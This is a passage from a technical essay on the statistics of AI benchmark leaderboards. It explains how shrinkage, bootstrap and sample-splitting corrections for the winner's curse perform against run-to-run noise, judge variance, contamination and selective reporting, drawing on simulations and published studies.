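If contamination raises every system's score by 5 points, shrinkage leaves the whole error in place, because the group mean rises by 5 points too. If it affects only one system in a large group, that system's estimate is too high by 5ρ points, where ρ is the reliability, or 4 points at a reliability of 0.8. The one-point reduction doesn't show that the method has detected contamination, because shrinkage adjusts an uncontaminated system with the same score by the same amount.

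Contamination that varies between systems can even weaken the correction. It spreads the scores further apart, and a method that accounts only for sampling error counts the added variance as real differences in ability. This raises the estimated reliability, so the method shrinks the contaminated leader's score less.

Selective reporting has a similar effect. If a developer tests ten equally good versions and publishes only the best result, a buyer who sees that one entry would correct it as if it were the only attempt. The lower scores of the other nine, if listed, would help show that the best score was lucky. Xu and colleagues say that contamination and selective reporting can add biases beyond the sampling error that their method corrects. To find these biases, a buyer needs information from outside the leaderboard, such as the number of versions a developer tried or results on tasks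 that no developer has seen.

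## Measurements: how benchmark noise differs from exam noise

Kelley developed his equation for pupils who sit an exam once. Applying it to a set of scores involves five assumptions:

- errors average zero over many versions of the test;
- one test taker's error is unrelated to another's;
- errors are about equally large for everyone;
- the group has a stable mean and reliability, and enough members to estimate them;
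- a second test would contain new questions of the same kind.

AI benchmarks often break all five. Researchers can measure some of the effects directly because an AI system, unlike a pupil, can attempt the same task many times without remembering its earlier attempts.

### Choice of tasks and repeated runs

A system that attempts the same task twice may pass once and fail once. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this run-to-run variation from the luck of which tasks the benchmark contains. If u is a system's chance of passing a particular task, and p is the average of u over all tasks, the variance of a single result is:

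p(1 − p) = variance of u across tasks + average of u(1 − u)

The variance of u comes from the choice of tasks, and the average of u(1 − u) comes from run-to-run variation. Suppose one system always passes half the tasks and always fails the rest, while another has a 50% chance of passing every task. On 500 tasks, both have a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, but the first system's noise comes entirely from the choice of tasks and the second's entirely from run-to-run variation. The standard errors in earlier sections therefore cover both sources if each system attempts each task once.

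*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured run-to-run variation on SWE-bench Verified. The study tested three models with two scaffolds and two settings for randomness, running each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation across runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. This table shows four combinations. The last two columns, calculated with the formula above, compare the run-to-run variation with the total noise in a single run.

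| Model and scaffold | Average score | Range over ten runs | Standard deviation between runs | Total standard error of one run | Share of variance from repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% | 61.8–65.0% | 1.1 | 2.2 | about a quarter |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% | 28.8–32.4% | 1.0 | 2.1 | about a quarter |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 31.6–37.0% | 1.5 | 2.1 | about half |
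| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% | 21.4–26.4% | 1.4 | 1.9 | about half |

The variation persisted even when Bjarnason and colleagues set the models to always choose the most likely next word. Small differences in the hardware's arithmetic can still change a word, and everything after it may then change too. In one case, two runs of Qwen3-32B began identically and then phrased the next step differently. One run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

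The share of variance in results that comes from run-to-run noise differs widely between benchmarks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) measures the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variance that comes from differences between tasks. It was about 0.70 on FRAMES, a benchmark of retrieval and reasoning, but 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest level of GAIA, whose questions require several skills. Run-to-run noise therefore made up about 30% of the variance on FRAMES and 70% on that level of GAIA. In *AgentLens* (2026), a mid-range model attempted a set of coding scenarios five times. Of 32 test cases, it passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16.

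Two tests with the same average score can also differ in how much the difficulty of their questions varies and how consistently models answer each question. *New Report*, a 2026 announcement by NIST, the American standards agency, describes two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. The models were fairly consistent on each question about simple tables, but some of these questions were much harder than others. On questions about formal logic, the difficulty varied less and the models were less consistent.

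### Prompts, scaffolds and hardware

The wording of the instructions usually affects scores less than the choice of tasks. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gave three models 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The choice of questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the models' average score, and prompt wording for 2.7%. Average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings.

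Messing excluded a fifth prompt wording, which did not ask for a letter answer, because many responses to it were cut off. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance from prompts to 70%. Prompt noise can therefore be small among sensible wordings but very large if one wording interferes with the scoring.

Scaffolds can matter more. Messing reanalysed results for 17 models in six scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 tasks that a system carries out by typing commands into a computer. Some models did unusually well or badly in particular scaffolds, and these differences had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Scores also vary with computing resources. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a 6-point difference on the same benchmark between the setups with the most and the least resources.

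A leaderboard that uses the same scaffold and hardware for everyone avoids some of these differences, but they return when a buyer runs the model in another setup. Kelley's correction is then too small if it covers only error from the choice of tasks and repeated runs. In the earlier example of strong systems on SWE-bench Verified, the true-score variance was 4, the error variance was 3.3 and the reliability was 0.55. If scaffolds added as much variation there as on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the error variance would rise by 3.5², or about 12, and the reliability would fall to about 0.2.

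### Human and AI judges

Many tasks have no single correct answer, so benchmarks use people or other AI models to judge the responses. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, Messing found that the choice among three AI judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety rating. Disagreements between judges about particular responses added 16.7%, and the choice of tasks within each type of hazard added 20.8%.

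Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured how well AI judges separate systems. The study used 350,000 judgments of open-ended answers, which the judges rated from 0 to 5. If one judge likes a system's style more than other judges do, that preference can affect every answer the system gives, so adding tasks does not average it out. With a single judge and unlimited tasks, the highest possible reliability is:

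variance between systems / (variance between systems + variance of judges' preferences for particular systems)

Anand estimated this limit with current AI judges at 0.80 for MT-Bench, 0.83 for AlpacaEval 2 and 0.92 for Arena-Hard, three benchmarks of open-ended requests. These limits apply to a varied mix of old and new systems. Among current frontier models, differences between systems accounted for only 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance in scores on three of the four sets of tasks Anand studied.

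The limit depends heavily on the scoring method. Using MT-Bench's own instructions and reference answers raised its limit from 0.62 to 0.80 on matched data. When judges chose the better of two answers instead of rating each one, the limit was 0.99. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, and for one system the difference was 25 points. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes most of this bias.

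Anand also found that AI judges were more self-consistent than human experts and much more self-consistent than crowd workers. But a consistent judge can still make the same mistake every time. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns that a standard reliability coefficient cannot detect such a mistake when all the scores come from one judge and one prompt, because the data contain no variation between judges.

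More data can make an interval misleading when all the scores come from one AI judge. Messing ran simulations with Chatbot Arena data, in which people had voted for the better of two responses. With 2,000 comparisons, 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained the full panel's average only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around that judge's own average.

Human votes depend on what people ask. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, analysed about 55,000 comparisons from the same source and found that the ranking of five models changed with prompt length and was less certain for long prompts. School essays raise similar problems when one examiner marks them all or pupils choose different questions. In all these cases, a Kelley correction based only on the number of tasks is too small.

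### Comparing systems on the same tasks

Results on individual tasks show how much luck two systems share. Suppose systems A and B attempt the same 500 tasks once each, with these results:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 350 | 45 |
| A fails | 35 | 70 |

A passes 395 tasks, or 79%, and B passes 385, or 77%. The 420 tasks on which they had the same result do not contribute to the gap, so A's lead comes entirely from winning 45 of the other 80 tasks. A paired comparison calculates the noise from these 80:

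standard error of the gap = √(45 + 35 − (45 − 35)²/500)/500 = 1.8 percentage points

If A and B had attempted different sets of 500 tasks, the standard error of A's lead would have been 2.6 points. A's 2-point lead is not significant at the usual 5% level in either case, since that would take a lead of about 3.5 points with the same tasks or 5.1 points with different ones.

The results of A and B in this example have a correlation of 0.53, which is typical of real systems. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared 40 pairs of models on an older public leaderboard. An unpaired comparison needed a median of 2.15 times as many tasks as a paired one. This factor is about 1/(1 − r), so the median correlation r was about 0.53, with a range from about 0.25 to 0.81.

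Wang compared many more pairs on a range of benchmarks and found that the variance of the gap between two scores was usually close to the variance of a single score. This implies a correlation, r, of about 0.5, since the variance of the gap is 2(1 − r) times the variance of one score when both are equally noisy. The correlation is higher if testers average many runs. In Messing's MMLU data, with run-to-run variation mostly averaged out, the shares of variance imply a correlation of about 0.7.

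At a correlation of 0.5, shared luck reduces the winner's curse among equally good systems by about 30% (the √(1 − r) factor). On the Intelligence Index, leaving out the office-project benchmark, the standard error of one score was at most about 1.5 points. At this correlation, the gap between two systems has the same standard error, so Claude Fable 5.2's 3-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra would be at least about two standard errors. Two equally good systems chosen in advance would show a gap this large at most about one time in twenty. If results on the index are as closely correlated as those Kotawala and Wang measured, the lead is probably at least partly real.

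Treating these errors as independent would make Kelley's correction too large for a comparison, as in the earlier cluster of ten systems. At a correlation of 0.5, the strong systems would share half of the error variance of 3.3, leaving 1.65 to affect comparisons between them. The reliability for comparisons is then 4/(4 + 1.65), or 0.71.

The shared error still affects each system's score. On new tasks, the whole group could move up or down together by about 1.3 points, and shrinking scores towards the group's mean cannot correct this because the mean moves too. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains that testing theory uses a separate reliability coefficient for each purpose. The generalizability coefficient (0.71 in this example) counts only errors that can change the order, so it suits rankings. The dependability coefficient (0.55) counts all errors, so it suits decisions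 about whether a score meets a fixed standard.

Pupils who sit the same paper also share the luck of which questions it contains, but exam boards can adjust pass marks when a paper is unusually hard. Benchmark scores usually aren't adjusted this way.

### Re-runs and new tasks

A re-run on the same tasks cannot show whether those tasks happened to suit a system. Suppose one run of DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym scaffold scores 4 points above its true score. About half the noise comes from run-to-run variation, so we would expect a re-run to score about 2 points lower. Removing the other 2 points, on average, would take new tasks. Averaging ten runs lowers the standard error from 2.1 to 1.6 points, but even unlimited runs on the same tasks would only lower it to 1.5.

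NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which corresponds to the true score. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because the intervals for generalized accuracy are wider.

Some leaderboards publish intervals that cover only the variation between re-runs. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Messing found that the published intervals separated 4 of 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also included variation from the choice of tasks and differences between scaffolds, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

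Repeated attempts are more useful when a benchmark has many tasks. In Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, each system attempts every task three times, but the three benchmarks have only 132, 66 and 124 tasks. If a system passes half of the 66 tasks, and its noise comes equally from the choice of tasks and from variation between runs, three attempts reduce its standard error from 6.2 to 5.0 points, and unlimited attempts would reduce it only to 4.4.

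Re-runs can be more informative about a system's lead than about its score, because luck with the tasks partly cancels between systems. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang found that the choice of problems typically added less than half as much noise to the gap between two models as run-to-run variation did, measured in standard errors. Run-to-run variation therefore typically made up more than four fifths of the variance in the gap. If the leaderboard used only one attempt per problem, a re-run would remove most of the luck in the winner's lead.

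That result does not hold everywhere. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, the choice of tasks caused most of the variation when the models used a less random setting, but run-to-run variation was larger at a more random one. If a leaderboard has already averaged many runs, most of the remaining luck comes from the choice of tasks. Kelley's equation predicts scores on new tasks, so it generally overstates the expected drop when a model is re-run on the same tasks.

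Tasks may also be less independent than the standard formula assumes. Suppose 500 tasks come in 50 groups of ten, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1 because the tasks require similar skills. This multiplies the error variance by 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9, and raises a standard error of 1.8 points to 2.5. Kotawala examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Treating the questions as independent, the benchmark was too small to reliably detect gaps of the observed size between 4 of the 9 neighbouring pairs. Grouping the questions by subject raised this to 6. Ignoring such groups makes Kelley's correction too small.

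### Small and changing groups

A leaderboard may have a few dozen entries, many of them closely related, while a national exam may have hundreds of thousands of candidates. On Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* page, 12 of the first 18 models listed come from Anthropic and OpenAI, including three versions of GPT-5.6. Epoch AI notes that each Terminal-Bench entry combines a model and a scaffold, so several entries can share one model.

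This makes the reliability hard to estimate. If scores are roughly normal, the typical error in a variance estimated from k independent entries is √(2/(k − 1)) times that variance, or about 32% for 20 entries. If the 20 entries are five models in four similar scaffolds each, the error is closer to 71%, the figure for five entries. In Anand's data, with 42 systems based on 14 models, the interval for the variance between systems was wider than the estimate. The smallest detectable difference between two systems, however, was known to within about 7%. A buyer can therefore know the noise in a lead quite well and still have little idea how far Kelley's equation should shrink it, so the correction could be too large or too small.

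Related entries also distort the group mean. If one model appears in ten scaffolds and another in one, the mean mostly reflects the first model. Counting each model once would avoid this but leave even fewer entries.

The group mean also rises as developers release better systems. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points above its predecessor on the Intelligence Index, less than a month after the predecessor had scored 57. Pupils' average ability rarely changes that fast. A mean calculated from old systems will be too low for a new one, which makes Kelley's correction too large by:

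(1 − ρ) × rise in the group mean

Suppose a new system scores 79%, recent systems average 76% and last year's averaged 70%. At a reliability of 0.55, the new system's estimated true score is 77.7% with the recent mean and 75.0% with the old one. Using only recent systems reduces the error from an outdated mean but leaves fewer scores for estimating the reliability. If a new system uses a method that none of the others share, there may be no suitable comparison group, and then Kelley's equation does not apply.

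### Scores near the ceiling

Kelley's equation uses the same error variance for every score, but the noise in a pass rate shrinks near 0% and 100%. On 500 tasks, the standard error is 2.2 points at 50%, 1.0 at 95% and 0.4 at 99%. An analyst who measures the noise on average systems scoring near 50% and applies it to a leader at 95% will use an error variance about five times too large, and so will correct the leader's score too much.

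As scores approach 100%, real differences between systems shrink faster than the standard errors, so the smaller errors do not make the ranking more reliable. In log-odds, a rise from 50% to 62% is the same size as a rise from 95% to about 97%, but the first is about 5.5 standard errors and the second only 2.

Mistakes in the answer key also matter more when scores are close to the maximum. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) studied a test that asks which meaning of a word fits a sentence. Language experts reviewed the most doubtful answers, changed 211 and removed 56 questions that had no good answer. On the corrected test, the best system scored 95.6%, and the top three families of models were statistically indistinguishable. The experts often disagreed about the right answer to hard questions.

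A wrong answer key can penalise the better system, and re-running the benchmark repeats the mistake. New tasks will not remove the problem either if their answer keys contain similar mistakes. Shrinkage cannot fix this because it assumes the answer key is right.

One solution is to remove tasks that have become too easy. Terminal-Bench did this in version 4.0, which also adjusted each task's time and computing power to reduce errors unrelated to ability. However, the new version has 66 tasks instead of 74, which slightly increases the sampling error.

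Another solution comes from computerised exams, which choose harder questions for pupils who are doing well. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied this method to language models. The chance that a system of ability θ passes a task of difficulty b is:

1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here a measures how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones. If P is the chance of passing, a task provides a²P(1 − P) units of information about the system's ability. A task that a system passes half the time provides about 25 times as much information as an equally sharp one that it passes 99% of the time. Hofmann and colleagues estimated a and b from the results of 102 models, then chose the most informative tasks for each new model. On MMLU, this method used one-fiftieth as many questions as random selection and gave less variable results.

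Their tests used models that were still in training, most of them far weaker than current frontier systems. The method also needs hard tasks to choose from, so it cannot restore differences between the leading systems on a benchmark they have almost completely solved.

### Errors that push scores up

Some errors raise scores on average, so adding more tasks of the same kind will not remove them. OpenAI found design problems and contamination in SWE-bench Verified, concluded that the benchmark no longer gave useful information about software development skills, and encouraged researchers to use another one. The standard errors for SWE-bench Verified in earlier sections cover only random error.

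A course that teaches mathematics raises a pupil's true score, but one that teaches how to take a particular exam may raise only the observed score. Similarly, tuning a system to a benchmark may improve it on all similar tasks or only on those in the benchmark. Two systems with the same benchmark score may therefore perform differently on other similar tasks, and only testing them on new tasks that neither developer has seen can show the difference.

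Retaking an exam and reporting the best result also raises scores. A pupil with three independent attempts can expect the best to be 0.85 standard errors too high. A developer who runs a system three times on the same tasks and publishes the best result benefits from run-to-run variation in the same way. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, which would add about 1.3 points to the best of three runs. Privately testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result can add more, because the versions may also differ in how well they suit the tasks.

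Kelley's correction is too small for all these errors because it removes only the expected luck of a single attempt. If a buyer knows that a developer made three attempts, they can subtract the extra 1.3 points before applying the equation. If contamination or tuning has raised the score by an unknown amount, no value of ρ gives the right answer.

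## Simulations: corrections tested against known true scores

In a simulation, researchers choose the true scores, generate noisy results from them, and measure how far each corrected score is from the truth. A buyer cannot run this check on a real system, because nobody has ever observed a real system's true score. Re-testing the system on new tasks only gives a second noisy score.

Without such a check, a biased method can remain popular for years. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) reviews 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* in which researchers used data to choose a policy. All but two estimated the policy's benefit with a statistical model fitted to past data, a method subject to the winner's curse. Researchers often defend it by saying that their model is accurate or that they split their sample. The review shows mathematically that large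 false benefits can appear even when all the usual defences hold.

### The m-out-of-N bootstrap

Xu and colleagues estimate the winner's curse by repeating the selection many times. Ideally they would draw new tasks from the whole population, rank the systems again, and compare each winner's score with its true score. Since they have only one benchmark, they use its tasks in place of the population and each system's observed score in place of its true score. Statisticians call this kind of substitution a bootstrap. For a benchmark with N tasks, the procedure is:

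1. Draw m of the N tasks at random, where m is smaller than N and the same task may come up more than once.
2. Score every system on the drawn tasks and rank the systems again.
3. Take the new winner's score on the drawn tasks and subtract the same system's score on the full benchmark.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(m/N) and subtract the result from the leader's observed score.

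The multiplication is needed because scores on m tasks are noisier than scores on N tasks by a factor of √(N/m). Each drawn task includes every system's result on it, so the procedure preserves the systems' shared luck without estimating a correlation. The same steps give a correction for second place, third place and so on.

A standard bootstrap draws N tasks instead of m, and it tends to underestimate the curse when systems are close. Suppose two systems both have a true score of 79%, their errors are independent, and one leads by 2 points on 500 tasks through luck. The bootstrap treats this lead as real, so the lucky system wins too many of the repeated selections. Drawing fewer tasks adds noise without changing the lead, so the lead has less effect on which system wins. This table shows the effect, calculated with normal errors. The lucky system should win 50% of the selections, and the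 curse should be 1.03 points.

| Tasks drawn | How often the lucky system wins | Estimated winner's curse, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78% | 0.76 |
| 268 | 72% | 0.87 |
| 41 | 59% | 1.00 |

Xu and colleagues normally set m to N^0.9, rounded down, which gives 268 tasks out of 500. In an earlier paper, *The Winner’s Curse in Data-Driven Decision-Making*, three of them used the same technique to correct the score of a single winner chosen from independent options.

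If systems fall into exact tiers, the correction provably removes the main part of the bias as the benchmark grows, provided that m also grows but becomes a negligible fraction of N. With the paper's choice of m, this fraction falls extremely slowly, from 0.54 at 500 tasks to 0.1 at ten billion. The proof is therefore little guide to how well the correction works on a benchmark of ordinary size.

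### A simulation based on SWE-bench Verified

To find out, Xu and colleagues built synthetic benchmarks that resembled SWE-bench Verified. They assumed that the chance of a system passing a task is:

1/(1 + e^(−(ability of the system + easiness of the task)))

They fitted this model to the results of 173 systems on 472 tasks, leaving out the 28 tasks on which every system had the same result. They then generated 100 benchmarks, each with 472 new tasks and the same 173 true scores. Because easy tasks are easy for all the systems, some of the luck in their scores is shared. The fitted model implies a correlation of a little under 0.5 between the results of two equally good leading systems, close to what Kotawala and Wang measured on real benchmarks.

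Xu and colleagues compared their method with three others, including the standard bootstrap and an empirical Bayes method fitted to the scores of all 173 systems.

The last method, sample splitting, divides the tasks into two random halves, picks the winner on one half, and scores that system on the other. The drop in its score from the first half to the second is an unbiased estimate of the winner's curse on a benchmark half the size. Xu and colleagues averaged this drop over 200 random splits, multiplied it by √(1/2) because the full benchmark has twice as many tasks, and subtracted the result from the leader's score on the full benchmark.

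The table gives the results for the top-ranked system in percentage points. The root mean squared error is the square root of the average squared error, so overestimates and underestimates both increase it.

| Correction | Average amount subtracted | Average error left | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| Empirical Bayes | 0.32 | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Standard bootstrap | 0.95 | 0.46 | 1.62 |
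| m-out-of-N bootstrap | 1.20 | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Sample splitting | 1.35 | 0.06 | 1.64 |

Sample splitting removed almost all of the bias, the m-out-of-N bootstrap about 85%, the standard bootstrap 68% and empirical Bayes 22%. With only 100 synthetic benchmarks, each average error has a standard error of about 0.15 points, so the true bias left by either sample splitting or the m-out-of-N bootstrap could be zero.

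The m-out-of-N bootstrap had the lowest root mean squared error. Sample splitting did slightly worse because the amount it subtracted varied more between benchmarks (a standard deviation of 0.49 points, compared with 0.29). Each half has only 236 tasks, so its ranking is noisier than the full one and often has a different winner.

Correction can remove most of the bias from a top score, but even with the best correction, the leader's estimated score typically differed from its true score by about 1.5 points.

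The bootstrap reduced the average error but made the errors more variable. The standard deviation of the winner's error was about 1.4 points before correction and about 1.5 after the m-out-of-N correction. The published figures imply a correlation of about −0.5 between the amount subtracted and the winner's actual excess, so the method tended to subtract least from the luckiest winners. A very lucky winner is usually further ahead of its rivals, and the bootstrap treats part of that lead as real. Shrinkage avoids this problem because it subtracts more from higher scores, but in this simulation it subtracted far too little.

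The simulation simplifies real leaderboards in at least two ways. Xu and colleagues used the fitted abilities as the true ones, but these already contain some luck from the original results. This probably spreads the systems too far apart and makes the simulated winner's curse too small. The simulation also treats two entries built on the same model as no more alike than any other pair, but real entries like these probably share more of their luck.

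### Why shrinkage removed so little of the bias

The empirical Bayes method described the true scores of all 173 systems with a single beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. With this distribution, the estimate for a system that passes x of its N tasks is:

estimated true score = (x + a)/(N + a + b)

The corrected score is the pass rate the system would have if *a* passes and *b* fails were added to its results. This equals Kelley's equation with a group mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*) and a reliability of *N*/(*N* + *a* + *b*). The method chooses *a* and *b* to fit the scores of all the systems. When those scores are widely spread, *a* and *b* are small compared with *N*, and the correction hardly changes the scores.

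In the simulation, the method lowered the top score by 0.32 points on average and the fifth-highest by 0.28, so it barely changed the gaps between the leaders, as in the earlier example of a tight cluster in a wide field. If the true scores had come from the fitted beta distribution and the errors had been independent, the average winner's curse would have been only about 0.3 points. But the simulated leaders were much closer together than we would expect from that distribution.

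Xu and colleagues also note that the method ignores the dependence between systems. This is unlikely to explain the result, because ignoring shared luck should make a method subtract too much.

The simulation's design also put shrinkage at a disadvantage. Every synthetic benchmark had the same 173 true scores, but a Bayesian estimate is meant to be right on average over true scores drawn from the prior. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, point out that even a Bayesian with the right prior needs an extra correction if a company tests a single product change many times and looks only at the tests that succeeded. The simulation is similar because it repeatedly tests the same 173 systems.

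A fairer test would draw new true scores for each synthetic benchmark from a population with as many close rivals at the top as a real leaderboard. The shrinkage method would allow for shared luck and use a prior that can represent such a group, for example by combining a narrow distribution for the leaders with a wide one for everyone else. Drawing the true scores from this prior would make the test too easy. In *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, an Amazon paper about product experiments, Kessler finds that Bayesian estimates avoid overstatement when the prior is correctly specified. A useful test would therefore also include populations that the prior fits badly.

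The 22% figure is good evidence against shrinking scores towards the mean of a whole leaderboard, but it does not show how well shrinkage would work within a well-chosen group of strong systems.

### Two systems and the choice of m

The bootstrap can also subtract too much. Xu and colleagues tested it on the earlier example of two systems that attempt 500 tasks, first with the usual 268 tasks in each draw and then with 41 (N^0.6). All figures are in percentage points.

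| | True scores 0.5 points apart | True scores 10 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Actual winner's curse | 1.25 | 0.01 |
| Average correction, drawing 268 tasks | 1.01 | 0.18 |
| Average correction, drawing 41 tasks | 1.21 | 0.82 |

When the systems were nearly equal, the smaller draw gave the more accurate correction. When they were 10 points apart, there was almost no bias to remove, but the method still lowered the winner's score by 0.18 points with 268 tasks and by 0.82 with 41. The difference between two scores on 41 tasks has a standard error of about 11 points, so the better system won about 81% of the repeated selections with 41 tasks, compared with 97% with 268.

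The best choice of m therefore depends on how far apart the true scores are, which a buyer does not know. Xu and colleagues studied this in a larger set of simulations with 2 to 100 independent systems. This table shows the root mean squared error for 100 systems with an average true score of 50% on 500 tasks. Unlike the earlier results, these figures average over every position on the leaderboard.

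| Spread of the true scores | Drawing 22 tasks | Drawing 268 tasks | Drawing 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Over 2 standard errors | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.30 |
| Over 15 standard errors | 2.36 | 2.14 | 2.15 |

Drawing 268 tasks was always close to the best choice except when the systems were all equal, which is unlikely on a real leaderboard. An analyst can roughly estimate the spread by dividing the range of observed scores by the standard error of one score. But ten equal and independent systems would have a range of about 3 standard errors by luck alone, so this ratio overstates how far apart such systems are.

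When the leader is clearly ahead, a large correction is more likely to come from a small m than from real bias. If lowering m makes the estimated correction several times larger, the original score may be closer to the true score than the corrected one is.

### Randomised experiments

Shrinkage did better in simulations by Berman and colleagues, who studied experiments that randomly assign people to different versions of a product or message. Choosing the version with the best average result creates the same bias as choosing the top system on a leaderboard.

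The simplest simulations compared two versions on 20 to 100 people in total, with 20,000 repetitions of each setting. The gap between the versions is given in standard deviations of one person's outcome. Cross-fitting chooses a winner on one half of the data and scores it on the other, then repeats this with the halves swapped and averages the two results. It was best at removing the bias in the winner's estimate for gaps of up to 0.5, but the uncorrected estimate was best for gaps of 0.8 or more.

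Expressing these gaps in standard errors makes them easier to apply to a benchmark. With 50 people per version, a gap of 0.2 standard deviations is one standard error of the difference, and a gap of 0.8 is four. If two systems score near 79% on the same 500 tasks and their results have a correlation of about 0.5, those gaps are equivalent to leads of about 2 and 7 points. The simulations therefore support leaving a 7-point lead uncorrected, but not a 2-point one.

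Berman and colleagues also tested a form of empirical Bayes that shrinks each result towards the average of all the versions. With only two versions, the data contain very little information about how much true values vary. For two scores with equal standard errors, their formula estimates the variance of the true scores as:

(gap² − 2 × standard error²)/2, or zero if this is negative

Suppose two systems score 79% and 77% with a standard error of 1.8 points. The formula gives zero, so both systems get an estimate of 78%, the average of their scores. If the scores are 60% and 50% with a standard error of 2.2 points, the formula lowers the winner's score by about 0.5 points, even though the score of a winner that is really 10 points better has almost no bias. Berman and colleagues warn that shrinkage can underestimate an option that is truly far better than the others.

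They then simulated experiments resembling those on Optimizely, a commercial testing platform. The baseline version succeeded with 63.3% of visitors. Each of the other versions had an 82% chance of no effect, and the real effects had a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. Each experiment divided 5,700 visitors among 2 to 10 versions. With ten versions, each result had a standard error of about 2 points, similar to that of a score on SWE-bench Verified.

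Shrinkage had the lowest mean squared error when there were few versions, but bootstrap corrections overtook it as the number grew. Cross-fitting removed bias best when there were few versions, while shrinkage and the bootstrap became more competitive with more. Shrinkage did much better here than in the simulation by Xu and colleagues, and differences in design may explain this. Berman and colleagues drew new true values for each simulated experiment, as the Bayesian argument requires. Most of their versions were also equally good, so the group average was a sensible value to shrink towards. In the SWE-bench simulation, most of the 173 systems were much weaker than the leaders, so their average was a poor guide to how good the leaders were.

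The Optimizely results are therefore more relevant to a short list of similar systems than to a whole leaderboard. Even for a short list, a buyer would have to adjust the shrinkage formula for shared luck, which these experiments do not have because different people see each version.

Berman and colleagues also measured the average loss from choosing a worse option. Always choosing the highest raw result gave the smallest loss, because it uses all the data. In the earlier example of two systems 2.4 points apart, choosing on half of the 500 tasks would raise the average loss from about 0.54 points to about 0.71. A buyer who uses sample splitting should therefore choose the system on all the tasks and use the halves only to correct its score, as Xu and colleagues do.

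A buyer may also want an interval for the winner's true score. In their two-version simulations, Berman and colleagues found that the hybrid method from Andrews and colleagues, described earlier, gave wider intervals than necessary. They developed an alternative that checks whether the leading options are nearly tied and widens the interval if they are. In the Optimizely simulations, its 95% intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time.

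### Shrinking unusual results less

Ordinary shrinkage pulls a truly exceptional result too far towards the average, as it did with Roberto Clemente. Mudd and colleagues, who work at Meta, developed a method that can shrink some results less than others. Their estimate for each experiment has the form of Kelley's equation, with this reliability:

λτ/(λτ + error variance)

Here τ measures how much true effects vary across all experiments, and λ is a factor specific to one experiment. If λ is 1 for every experiment, the method is ordinary shrinkage. Otherwise, an unusually large result raises the estimate of λ, and the method shrinks that result less.

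For example, suppose a group of strong systems has a true-score variance of 4 and an error variance of 3.3. Ordinary shrinkage would take 4.5 points off a score that is 10 points above the group mean. If that surprising score raised λ to 5, the reduction would be only 1.4 points.

Mudd and colleagues tested the method in simulations where the prior was wrong in one of three ways: the assumed mean was incorrect, extreme effects were more common than assumed, or a second, related outcome had influenced which experiments were selected. Ordinary shrinkage worked best when the prior was right, but the new method held up better when the prior was wrong and outperformed the raw estimates in every setting.

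They also used 167 real experiments that the company had repeated. Compared with the raw results, ordinary shrinkage reduced the average absolute difference from the repeat by 12%, and the new method reduced it by 21%. Part of the remaining difference comes from noise in the repeats. This is good evidence that shrinkage improves predictions for similar experiments, but the figures are averages over all 167, so they do not show how much bias remained in the most successful ones.

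For a leaderboard, the method would be most useful when one system might really be far better than the rest of a sensibly chosen group. In the SWE-bench simulation, shrinkage towards the mean of a wide field was already too weak. The method would weaken it further for scores far from that mean, leaving even more of the winner's curse in place.

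## Audits: the winner's curse on published leaderboards

An auditor can test a correction on a real leaderboard by holding back some of the benchmark's tasks. Xu and colleagues did this on 14 benchmarks from five families: SWE-bench (software engineering), Tau2-Bench (customer service), LiveBench (coding, language and instruction following), and AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench (open-ended requests scored by an AI judge).

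### The split-task test

For each benchmark, Xu and colleagues repeated these steps 200 times:

1. Divide the tasks at random into two halves.
2. Rank all the systems on the first half, and calculate the m-out-of-N correction from that half alone.
3. Score the winner of the first half on the second half.
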